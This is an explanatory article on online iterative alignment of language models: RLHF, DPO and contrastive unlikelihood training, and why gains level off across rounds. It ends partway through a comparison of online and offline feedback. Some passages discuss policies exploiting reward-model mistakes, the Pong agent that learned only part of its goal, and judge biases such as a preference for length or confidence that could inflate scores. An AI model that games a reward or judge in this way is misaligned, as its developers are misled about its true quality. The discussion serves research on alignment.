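# Online iterative alignment of language models and why its gains level off

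## What happens in one round of online iterative alignment?

Online iterative alignment trains a language model in repeated rounds to bring its answers closer to what people want. In each round, the current model answers a set of prompts (questions or instructions), a judge assesses the answers, and developers retrain the model on the assessments. The retrained model then answers the next set of prompts. Before these rounds begin, developers train the model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then to imitate good example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

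*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance "tends to plateau after a few rounds", and that in earlier work it usually improved for three. Researchers have offered several explanations, each concerning a different part of the round: the judge may be too inaccurate, the model may lack knowledge that feedback cannot supply, or the training procedure or the measurement may be at fault.

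### One prompt from start to finish

In reinforcement learning terms, the model being trained is the policy. For a prompt x, the policy assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y | x), so the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. The method depends on this variation because a judge can only rank answers that differ.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the policy also acts as the judge. Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float on water?" and the policy samples four answers: one correct and clear, one correct but rambling, one vague, and one claiming that ice is heavier than water. A second prompt asks the same model to grade each answer from 0 to 5 with a short justification. Because grades vary between attempts, Yuan and colleagues ran the grading three times and took the average. If the averages are 4.3, 3.7, 2.3 and 1.0,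 the top answer becomes the chosen response in a preference pair, the bottom answer becomes the rejected one, and the middle two are dropped. If the top and bottom scores were tied, there would be no pair.

Other prompts go through the same steps. Yuan and colleagues collected 3,964 pairs this way for one update and 6,942 for the next. Each update makes the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The aim is for this change to carry over to prompts outside the training set. The updated policy then answers new prompts, and the judge evaluates those answers.

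Rounds vary widely in size. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with 8 or 16 answers per prompt (the paper gives both figures) and a separate model as judge. Yasunaga and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of 50,000 prompts, or ten million answers a round.

### Offline and online feedback

With offline feedback, the cheaper alternative, developers collect assessments once, before training, often on answers from other models, and reuse them unchanged. After enough training, the policy produces answers unlike any in the stored data, and the stored assessments are little help in judging them. Dong and colleagues cite an early Anthropic project in which the trained policy's answers were on average more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as probable under that policy as under the model it started from.

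The idea of refreshing feedback during training predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices by giving behaviour a score for quality, the agent learned to maximise that score, and its new behaviour supplied the next clips. The team collected comparisons and trained both the reward model and the agent at the same time. When they gathered comparisons only at the beginning, results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless identical volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and there were no new comparisons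 to correct it.

Researchers applied the same loop to language models within a few years. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists a 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues among the early examples and gives two names for the practice, iterated and online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The best-known early account is from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated both the reward model and the policy roughly every week. They had noticed that the reward model's scores became less reliable at the high end and suspected that its training data contained too few good answers. So they had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policy, mixed these comparisons with the older ones, trained a new reward model and then a new policy, and repeated the process. The comparisons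 also became harder to judge. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between answers from the earliest models but on only 67% between answers from the later, online-trained ones.

The word "online" has no settled meaning here. Bai and colleagues called their own use of it unconventional because they trained a new model each time instead of continuing to train the same one. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that methods that gather data in batches after each model update are, strictly speaking, "partially online".

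### Scores, pairs and written judgments

Feedback comes in three forms. The first is a score for a single answer. Yasunaga and colleagues had people rate answers from 0 ("unusable") to 10 ("outstanding") and trained a language model to judge answers the same way. Whole-number scores were too coarse to rank 200 answers because many tied at 9. The team therefore averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, which yields values such as 9.21. This change alone added 17 points on RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better answer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score an answer as right or wrong.

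A preference pair records only which of two answers is better. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people were much more consistent when comparing than when giving absolute scores. For example, it is easier to say which of two essays is better than to decide whether one deserves a six or a seven.

A written judgment describes what is right or wrong with an answer. It carries the most information of the three, but most methods discard nearly all of it. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the judge writes up to 100 words of justification followed by a score, and only the score decides which answers enter the training pair. A few methods, including contrastive unlikelihood training, train on the words as well.

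Turning scores into pairs is easy: take the best and the worst. Going from pairs to scores requires an assumption about how preferences arise, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden quality r and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

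If two responses have equal quality, each has a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the better response's probability to about 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Adding the same amount to both qualities doesn't change the probability, so the scale has no natural zero. Chess ratings work on the same principle. To build a reward model, developers take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula.

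The Bradley-Terry model fits human preferences imperfectly. It implies that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must usually prefer A to C, but real preferences may not follow this pattern. It also implies that the chance of a rater choosing the worse answer approaches zero when the other is far better. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their raters, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater had chosen at random. Dong and colleagues concede that the model may not capture complex preferences but consider it a useful approximation.

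### Three ways to train on the feedback

Best-of-n fine-tuning is the simplest method. The policy samples n answers to a prompt, the judge picks the best, and developers train the policy to imitate it, exactly as in supervised fine-tuning. Yasunaga and colleagues used this method for most of their work. The method doesn't directly teach the policy what to avoid, and if all n answers are bad, the policy trains on the least bad one.

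Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes high-scoring answers more likely; then the cycle repeats, typically many thousands of times. Left alone, this process would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highly, including answers that exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The quantity to maximise is

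average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers that the current policy produces. It is zero when the current policy and the reference are identical. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the current policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms, as everywhere below). The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

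*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Its practical importance is less clear. Bai and colleagues set their penalty coefficient to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

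The standard algorithm for this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a lot of memory because it keeps four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value network, which predicts how much reward to expect. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the value network and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If two of four answers to a mathematics problem are right, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the right ones count as +0.5 and the wrong ones as −0.5. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every value is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

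Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over all possible answers. But the equation can be solved for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains contains only the policy and its reference. Training then consists in making this loss small over all pairs:

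loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the chosen answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer)),

where the log-ratio of an answer is log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

In the floating-ice example, with β = 0.1, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, the policy equals its reference before the update, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then raises the log-ratio of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the chosen answer becomes about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The gap between the log-ratios is now 5, which β scales to 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to about 0.474. The pair's weight in the next update also drops, from 0.5 to about 0.38, because the policy already ranks the two answers correctly.

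The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the chosen answer's log-ratio had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6, the loss would still be 0.474, even though the policy would have become less likely to give the chosen answer.

DPO was originally an offline method, and Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public preference datasets. Running it in rounds brings back the need for a separate judge, which DPO had removed, because someone or something has to label the new pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the usual process. Developers first train a preference model on stored comparisons. In each round, they use it to select the best and worst of several new answers to each prompt, then apply DPO to those pairs. Each round typically uses a separate share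 of the prompts.

### The choices that each round forces

From the second round on, developers face decisions that do not arise in a single pass. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) identify three when a reward model is used: which preference data to train it on, which of the accumulated reward models to use, and which checkpoint (saved copy) of the policy to start from. A fourth decision is which prompts to use. Four well-documented recipes differ in these choices.

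| Recipe | Prompts in each round | Judge | Earlier data | Training starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | New crowdworker conversations, plus model-generated prompts | Reward model, retrained with new human comparisons | Mixed with the new | The initial model |
| Dong and colleagues | 20,000 new ones | Fixed reward model | Kept | The last round's model |
| Yuan and colleagues | New ones from a fixed model | The policy itself, so it changes each round | Newest pairs only | The last round's model |
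| Yasunaga and colleagues | 50,000 unused ones | Fixed language model | Kept | The base model, before any fine-tuning |

Old prompts are already available, but the policy has learned particular answers to them, and Yasunaga and colleagues argue that its new answers will lack variety. A fixed judge needs no retraining and makes rounds comparable, but it repeats the same errors in every round, on answers that differ more and more from its training data. Keeping all earlier data gives the reward model more to learn from, but training takes more compute as rounds accumulate. Wolf and colleagues also consider sampling from each round to keep the total amount of data constant.

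Continuing from the last round's checkpoint saves computation. Dong and colleagues say that it halved their training time with no visible loss. Wolf and colleagues warn that bad habits from an early round can stay in the model, or that its answers can become so uniform that later rounds have no useful differences to train on. Starting over avoids both problems but repeats the work.

The reference policy in the KL penalty can also either stay fixed or change each round, and papers do not always state prominently which they use. Dong and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, so the penalty measured how far the policy had moved from that model. If the reference is instead updated to the latest model each round, the penalty starts again from zero, and the policy can drift far from the SFT model even if each round's penalty is small.

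### Large rounds and continuous reinforcement learning

Training methods differ in how often they update the model that writes the answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a single number, s, which counts the training updates between each refresh of that model's weights. It ranges from 1 in fully online training, where the weights are refreshed after every update, to infinity in offline training, where they never are. The paper also tests values of 5, 10 and 100. The rounds described above are closer to offline training than these, because a round in the style of Dong and colleagues, with 20,000 pairs, batches of 128 and two passes through the data, takes roughly 310 updates.

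PPO and GRPO normally run at or near the online end, and DPO can too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a version of DPO that samples new answers, scores them with a reward model and forms new preference pairs at every step. Such a setup has no distinct rounds, so a plateau appears as a flattening performance curve rather than a round with little gain.

Continuous training keeps the answers current with the policy, but it does not update the reward model. In their experiments on open-ended instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues used one off-the-shelf reward model throughout, so even at s = 1 a fixed model scored answers from a policy that changed at every step. Their mathematics experiments avoided this problem because a program compared the final answer with a known solution, and that check stays valid as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues updated the policy and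 the reward model on different timescales. Within a round, PPO trained the policy on a steady supply of new answers scored by a frozen reward model, and about once a week they updated the reward model with new human comparisons.

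## What did the study that proposed the two explanations do and find?

Two of the explanations for the plateau, an inaccurate judge and missing knowledge, come from a few lines in *Reasons to Reject* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which appeared as a preprint in December 2023 and, after revision, at a conference the following year. The team trained a chat model for five rounds on written judgments of its own answers. The model's main score rose for four rounds and fell slightly in the fifth. The team offered the two possible reasons but did not pursue them, because their subject was a new way of learning from criticism. The details of that method are still relevant to the plateau because they determine how a wrong judgment can harm the model and what the model can learn from a correct one.

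### Earlier ways to train on criticism

Three existing methods served as comparisons. Forward prediction trains the model to write a judgment when given a prompt and an answer, in the hope that practice at criticising will improve its own answers. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) has the model rewrite its answer using the judgment, then trains it on the rewrite. Hindsight methods put the judgment into the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received it, so that the model learns to give good answers after praise and bad ones after criticism.

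Xu and colleagues found a weakness in each method. Learning to write judgments improves a model's answers only indirectly. ILF assumes that a model can always use a judgment to write a better answer, but a weak model may be unable to do so. Hindsight training includes bad answers among its targets, which may make the model more likely to produce them.

### Contrastive unlikelihood training, step by step

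Contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT) also puts judgments into the prompt, but it uses them to find the faulty words in an answer. It starts from a prompt, an answer and a judgment, and treats the judgment as part of the request. An answer that claims ice is heavier than water is a poor reply to "Why does ice float on water?" It is a perfectly good reply to the same question with the added instruction that the answer should get the density of ice wrong. This gives three kinds of training example:

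| Label in the paper | Answer | Judgment in the prompt | What the answer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align-P | Good | Real praise | The question, with or without the judgment |
| Align-N | Flawed | Real criticism | The question only when the criticism is included |
| Misalign | The same flawed answer | Invented praise | Neither |

The second step compares Align-N with Misalign. The model reads the flawed answer twice, once after the real criticism and once after the invented praise, and each time it gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Most tokens come out about equally likely in both readings. A token at the heart of the error should be much more likely after the criticism, which has told the model to expect that error. CUT flags the token y_t as inappropriate if

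p(y_t | x, j⁻, earlier tokens) > λ × p(y_t | x, j⁺, earlier tokens),

where x is the prompt, j⁻ the real criticism and j⁺ the invented praise. The number λ is at least 1. A higher value flags fewer tokens, with fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

Suppose the flawed answer begins "Ice floats because it is heavier", and λ is 1.2. The model gives "heavier" a probability of 0.40 after the criticism and 0.10 after the praise. Since 0.40 is more than 1.2 × 0.10, CUT flags the word. The model gives "because" a probability of 0.70 after the criticism and 0.68 after the praise. Since 0.70 is less than 1.2 × 0.68, CUT doesn't flag it.

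Training then treats the two groups of tokens in opposite ways. For a flawed answer of N tokens, the first part of the loss is

L₁ = −(1/N) × [Σ log p_t over unflagged tokens + α × Σ (p_t⁻)^γ × log(1 − p_t) over flagged tokens].

Here p_t is the probability the model gives the token without criticism, and p_t⁻ is its probability after the criticism. The first sum is ordinary imitation. The second is unlikelihood training, in which the loss falls as the flagged token becomes less likely. The number α sets the strength of this penalty, and the factor (p_t⁻)^γ concentrates it on the tokens that the criticism made most likely. With α and γ both equal to 1, the word "heavier" adds about 0.04 to the sum at a probability of 0.10, but would add about 0.28 if the model had given it a probability of 0.50. The penalty is therefore strongest where the model gives a mistaken token a high probability.

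The second part of the loss, L₂, is plain imitation. The model learns to produce good answers from the prompt alone, and to produce flawed answers only when the criticism is in the prompt. The total loss is L₁ + L₂.

When Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that it depends heavily on finding the right tokens. Training failed to converge when they penalised every token of a flawed answer. When they dropped L₁, the chat model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell to 39.01 from 45.44 before training. The full method raised it to 52.58.

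If GPT-4 criticises a correct sentence, the model therefore learns to avoid it. If GPT-4 overlooks an error, the tokens that contain it stay unflagged, and the model learns to imitate them.

### Results with stored judgments

The team first tested CUT offline on 1,317 examples from Shepherd, an existing collection of criticisms. Their main measure was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. CUT raised the score of LLaMA2-13b, which had no instruction training, from 1.87 to 61.06. Hindsight, the best of the earlier methods, raised it to 10.22. For LLaMA2-chat-13b, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, CUT raised the score from 81.09 to 90.73. ILF combined with DPO raised the chat model's score to 83.22, while forward prediction and Hindsight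 both lowered it to below 40.

CUT also beat DPO in a comparison using 1,000 instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. On AlpacaEval, it scored 37.54 points higher than DPO when both started from LLaMA2-13b, and 23.04 points higher when both started from the chat model. Xu and colleagues concede that a fair comparison is difficult, and this one favours CUT. UltraFeedback's own judgments mostly praise the answers, and CUT learned little from them, so the team had GPT-4 write new, more critical ones. DPO used the original scores. DPO also normally starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, which LLaMA2-13b had not.

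The problem with UltraFeedback's judgments also matters for training in rounds. CUT needs criticism to find flawed tokens, so it can identify few of them when the judgments contain little criticism.

### Five rounds with GPT-4 as judge

For the online experiment, Xu and colleagues started again from LLaMA2-chat-13b. In each round, they had the current model answer 1,000 new instructions from Stanford Alpaca, a general-purpose collection. GPT-4 wrote a judgment of each answer, and they used CUT to train the model on the answers and judgments. GPT-4 praised most answers in the early data, and they found that discarding some of the praised examples improved training.

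The study tracked five benchmarks: AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA, MMLU (exam questions across many academic subjects), ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a short text).

| Model | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat-13b before training | 81.09 | 45.44 | 54.52 | 58.02 | 79.89 |
| Offline, 1,317 stored judgments | 90.73 | 52.58 | 55.00 | 58.45 | 79.86 |
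| Online, round 1 | 89.75 | 50.56 | 54.62 | 58.02 | 79.55 |
| Online, round 2 | 90.23 | 51.67 | 54.83 | 57.94 | 79.18 |
| Online, round 3 | 91.04 | 52.69 | 55.00 | 58.11 | 79.99 |
| Online, round 4 | 91.68 | 52.56 | 55.02 | 58.36 | 79.23 |
| Online, round 5 | 90.68 | 52.96 | 55.20 | 58.45 | 79.19 |

Xu and colleagues write that the first online round beat offline training on both TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, and conclude that judgments of a model's own answers are more effective. But in their table, the online model scored lower than the offline one after that round, with 50.56 against 52.58 on TruthfulQA and 89.75 against 90.73 on AlpacaEval. It did not pass the offline model on both tests until the third round. The paper went through revision, so the claim may be left over from an earlier set of results.

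A weaker claim, that each new criticism helped more than a stored one, could still be true. All 1,317 offline examples were criticisms. In the first online round, GPT-4 judged 713 of the 1,000 answers to be satisfactory, which left only 287 to criticise. The online model still came within a point of the offline one on AlpacaEval, with about a fifth as many criticisms. But Shepherd supplied the offline criticisms and GPT-4 the online ones, so the advantage may come from using GPT-4 as the critic rather than from criticising the model's own answers. A proper test would use the same judge and the same number of criticisms for both models, and some later comparisons of online and offline feedback come closer to this.

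### The two explanations

The AlpacaEval score fell by one point in the fifth round, and Xu and colleagues "speculate" about two causes. One is that GPT-4's judgments contain inaccuracies and are no longer good enough to improve a model as strong as the one from round four. The other is that the model lacks knowledge in certain fields, such as mathematics and science, which judgments cannot adequately make up for.

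No experiment in the paper separates the two explanations. To test the first, the team could have had people check GPT-4's judgments from each round to see whether its error rate rose as the answers improved. Bai and colleagues had found a similar problem with their reward model, which agreed with people less often on answers from later models. To test the second, the team could have sorted the remaining criticisms by subject. If missing knowledge was the cause, faults of style and omission should have become rarer over the rounds, leaving mostly errors in mathematics and science. Other researchers have since changed the judge or tested knowledge directly.

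The existing table offers some indirect evidence on knowledge. Over five rounds, MMLU rose by 0.68 points and ARC by 0.43, while AlpacaEval rose by almost 10. This fits the idea that criticism improves how a model answers more than what it knows, but it doesn't explain why the gains levelled off when they did. MMLU and ARC were just as flat while AlpacaEval was rising, so a lack of new knowledge did not prevent those gains. The explanation works only if the model had run out of other faults to correct by round five, which the paper doesn't measure.

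CUT may also be part of the reason that judgments could not supply knowledge. Suppose the model writes that ice floats because it is heavier than water, and GPT-4's judgment says that ice is less dense. The judgment enters the prompt and helps to locate the error, but CUT trains the model only on its own answers, not on the judgment's text. Training lowers the probability of "heavier", and the replacement comes from words that were already probable, so the correction works if "lighter" is among them. If the model has not learned the answer to a chemistry question, it may produce another wrong one. ILF could pass on more of a judgment's content because it trains the model on an answer rewritten using the judgment. The second explanation may therefore describe a limit of CUT more than a limit of written feedback.

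### How much of the fifth-round drop is noise?

A win rate comes from a limited number of prompts, and a different set of prompts would have given a slightly different result. For a true win rate p measured on n prompts, the standard error (the typical size of this sampling difference) is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, according to AI-Radar's *AlpacaEval*. With that many prompts, the binomial standard error is 0.97 percentage points for the round-four score of 91.68% and 1.02 for the round-five score of 90.68%. The same formula reproduces the standard errors in the leaderboard on the software page of AlpacaEval's *alpaca eval*: 0.7 for GPT-4 at 95.3, 1.1 for Claude at 88.4, and 1.2 for ChatGPT at 86.1.

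The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.97² + 1.02²) ≈ 1.4 points.

The observed drop of 1.00 is about 0.7 of that. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much nearly half the time.

The errors are not fully independent, because both models answered the same prompts, and a prompt that one finds hard is probably hard for the other. This makes the comparison more precise. The scores correspond to 738 wins for the round-four model and 730 for the round-five model, out of 805 prompts. This drop of eight wins would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the verdict changed on no more than 16 prompts, for instance with 12 wins turning into losses and 4 losses into wins. The round-five model would therefore have to lose at least 63 of the 67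 comparisons that the round-four model lost, which seems unlikely after another round of training.

By the same calculation, the gains just before the drop may also be noise. AlpacaEval rose by 1.93 points between rounds one and four, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 if the errors are independent. Still, three increases in a row make a small real improvement plausible. By contrast, the first round added 8.66 points, which is about five standard errors and four-fifths of the total gain up to round four.

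These scores are equally consistent with the model improving for four rounds and then stopping, as Xu and colleagues describe it, and with it making nearly all its progress in the first round and then levelling off. The TruthfulQA score rose more steadily, from 50.56 in round one to 52.69 in round three, and then hardly changed, peaking at 52.96 in round five.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than these figures, because the formula accounts only for sampling error. Each round used one set of 1,000 instructions and produced one score. Training the round-five model again on another 1,000 instructions could have changed the result.

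### GPT-4 on both sides of the experiment

GPT-4 wrote the judgments used in training and also scored the models on AlpacaEval, which is a problem for the first explanation. Suppose GPT-4 consistently prefers confident answers, even when the confidence is misplaced. Training on its judgments would make the model sound more confident, and GPT-4 would then give the model higher scores for it. The score could keep rising even if true quality stalled or fell. Errors that the training judge and the evaluator share would therefore hide a plateau in quality, so they cannot have caused the plateau in this score.

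Errors that training and evaluation do not share could still slow the gains. GPT-4 criticised a single answer during training but compared two answers in the evaluation. It might wrongly fault a calculation when criticising it alone, yet choose correctly when it sees the calculation beside another. Random mistakes in the judgments would also weaken the training without inflating the model's evaluation score. The judge explanation remains possible in this narrower form, but the study used no independent judge, human or otherwise, to check it.

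The shared judge also makes the early gains harder to interpret. The AlpacaEval leaderboard carries a warning that GPT-4 may favour longer answers and models trained on GPT-4's output. According to AI-Radar, some models scored higher on the version used here by writing longer answers, which GPT-4 tended to prefer even when the extra text was filler. A later version, AlpacaEval 2.0, corrects for length. Some of the rise from 81 to 91 could reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences. It is somewhat reassuring that the model also improved by about seven points on TruthfulQA, which GPT-4 did not judge in this study.

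### A benchmark with little room left

By the fourth round, the model was winning more than 90% of comparisons. The same paper reports offline results for five other chat models, which help show how much higher a score could go.

| Model | AlpacaEval before CUT | After offline CUT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 69.33 | 82.75 | 13.42 |
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 71.40 | 86.94 | 15.54 |
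| gemma-7b-it | 78.51 | 81.96 | 3.45 |
| LLaMA2-13b-chat | 81.09 | 90.73 | 9.64 |
| LLaMA2-70b-chat | 92.70 | 93.04 | 0.34 |
| llama3-8b-instruct | 93.79 | 94.09 | 0.30 |

Models that started above 92 gained almost nothing, and none finished above 94.09. GPT-4 scores only 95.3 on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, even with GPT-4 as the judge. Scores level off partly because AlpacaEval measures how often a model beats text-davinci-003. Once a model wins nearly every comparison, further improvement barely changes its score, even if people would notice the improvement in use. On the prompts it still loses, text-davinci-003's answer may already be good, or GPT-4's choice may be close to random.

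Gemma is an exception to this pattern. It started lower than LLaMA2-13b-chat but gained only 3.45 points, so the starting score does not fully determine the gain. LLaMA2-13b-chat was also not quite at the top of the scale, since a score near 94 was evidently possible, two or three points above its best. A ceiling would explain why progress became slow and hard to measure, but not, by itself, why it stopped completely at 91.68.

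### Running out of criticism

In the first round, the useful feedback came from the 287 unsatisfactory answers. The 713 satisfactory ones contained no flawed tokens for CUT to find, so training on them could only reinforce what the model already did, and the team kept only some of them.

If the share had stayed the same in every round, five rounds would have produced 1,435 criticisms, slightly more than the 1,317 in the offline experiment. The final scores are also close. The model scored 90.68 on AlpacaEval after five online rounds and 90.73 after the single offline pass. On TruthfulQA, it scored 52.96 and 52.58, respectively. Perhaps a few hundred criticisms bring most of the benefit and another thousand add little, whether they are new or stored.

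Later rounds of equal size probably contained fewer criticisms, because a better model gives GPT-4 less to criticise. The gains could therefore have shrunk even if the judge had been perfectly accurate and the model had lacked no knowledge, because 1,000 ordinary instructions no longer exposed many faults. GRPO has a similar problem when every answer in a group is correct. Xu and colleagues do not consider this possibility, but they could have tested it at little extra cost by using harder instructions, or more instructions in each round.

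### Judges trained from the model itself

GPT-4 is expensive, and using it as the judge assumes that a much stronger model already exists. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to build a judge from LLaMA2-chat-13b, the model they were aligning. They trained one version on 3,000 of the judgments GPT-4 had written during the online rounds and another on all 5,000. Each version then judged LLaMA2-chat-13b's answers to 1,000 new instructions, and the researchers used CUT to train LLaMA2-chat-13b on these judgments.

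The judge trained on 5,000 examples raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 4.17 points and its TruthfulQA score by 3.02. These gains were roughly half of those from GPT-4's judgments in the first online round, which were 8.66 and 5.12 points. The judge trained on 3,000 examples had little effect.

This is the closest the paper comes to testing the first explanation, because it varies the quality of the judge while keeping the policy and the method the same. Worse judges clearly produced smaller gains. But each trained judge ran for only one round, on a model with plenty of room to improve. The paper did not test whether a judge better than GPT-4 would have improved the round-five model, and in late 2023 the team had no obviously better judge to try.

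Xu and colleagues also tried to improve the judge they had trained themselves by adding Shepherd's 1,317 judgments to its training data, but it got worse. One of its new judgments read, "The original answer 100 is incorrect. The correct answer should be 100." They suspected that Shepherd's mathematics and reasoning problems were too hard for a model of this size to understand, and suggested that good judgments might require a larger model. They also proposed having human annotators occasionally correct the errors that build up when a model learns from an AI judge.

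The failure suggests that the two explanations overlap. A judge that cannot solve a mathematics problem will often misjudge answers to it, so its inaccuracy comes from a lack of knowledge. Here the judge and the policy came from the same model, so both are likely to be weak in the same subjects. The policy makes errors that the judge cannot recognise, and because the judge does not criticise them, CUT trains the policy to repeat them.

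## Is feedback on a model's current answers better than stored feedback?

In most controlled comparisons, a model improves more from feedback on its current answers than from stored feedback, often by a wide margin. Some weaker models are an exception, and part of the advantage seems to come from the judge rather than the current answers. Xu and colleagues could not separate these two effects because their online and offline runs also used different critics.

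### Why freshness should matter

Suppose a policy can give four answers to "Why does ice float on water?" Answer A is correct but rambling. B claims that ice is heavier than water. C explains clearly that ice is less dense, and D says confidently that trapped air bubbles hold the ice up. The stored data contain one comparison, in which A beats B, collected when the policy mostly gave those two answers. After some training, it gives A 2% of the time, B 1%, C 37% and D 60%.

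Training on the stored pair now corrects a mistake that the policy makes 1% of the time, but doesn't directly correct D, the mistake it usually makes. The DPO loss for this pair depends only on the probabilities of A and B. If those stay at 2% and 1%, a policy that gives C 90% of the time and D 7% has the same loss as one that gives C 7% of the time and D 90%. A new pair in which C beats D would give the two policies different losses.

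The stored data here lack what theorists call coverage. Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the source of the stored data produces answer y to prompt x, and π*(y | x) the probability that the best possible policy does. Offline training can find that policy only if μ(y | x) > 0 wherever π*(y | x) > 0. Theoretical work often assumes that μ covers every possible answer. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) consider this unrealistic in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Even a positive probability may not help much. If the source produces answer C once in a million tries, a dataset with two answers per prompt will almost certainly not contain it.

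A reward model can score the policy's new answers even though nobody has compared them, but it may score them wrongly if it learned only from the stored answers. Tang and colleagues trained a model to judge answers, froze it, and found that its accuracy fell as the policy's answers moved away from the stored data. Fresh answers therefore help only if the model judging them can still rank them correctly.

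### Three changes that "online" can mean

When developers move from stored to fresh feedback, they can have the current policy write the answers, have an existing judge label them, and retrain the judge on new data. The first two changes usually happen together because new answers always need new labels, but label quality can still vary.

The terms are also confusing because training can be both on-policy and offline. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) defines training as on-policy if the latest version of the model wrote the answers, and as offline if labelling and training are separate steps. By these definitions, a round that labels 20,000 new answers and then trains on them starts on-policy but is still offline.

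The comparisons below concern fresh answers and the labels an existing judge gives them. The researchers did not retrain a separate judge on new data in any of these comparisons.

### The first comparisons, from 2024

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo et al., 2024) adapted DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to online training. At each step, the policy wrote two answers to a prompt, another language model picked the better one, and the policy trained on that pair. The tasks were summarising posts and holding helpful and harmless conversations. In human evaluations, the online versions beat the offline versions of the same methods about 66% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no difference. The answers and the labels were both new, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

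Tang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They used a gold judge with 11 billion parameters in place of human raters to relabel four sets of stored pairs, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. They trained the offline policy directly on these pairs. For the online policy, they trained a proxy judge with 770 million parameters on the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new answers. They trained both policies with the IPO loss and used the gold judge to measure their win rates on 2,048 prompts.

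The online policy reached a higher peak on all four tasks, with the largest differences in summarisation and helpfulness. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The comparison favoured offline training, because the team had tried many settings for it and had barely tuned the online method. The online policy had no extra information about the gold judge's preferences, because the proxy judge was trained only on the stored pairs.

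The team then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
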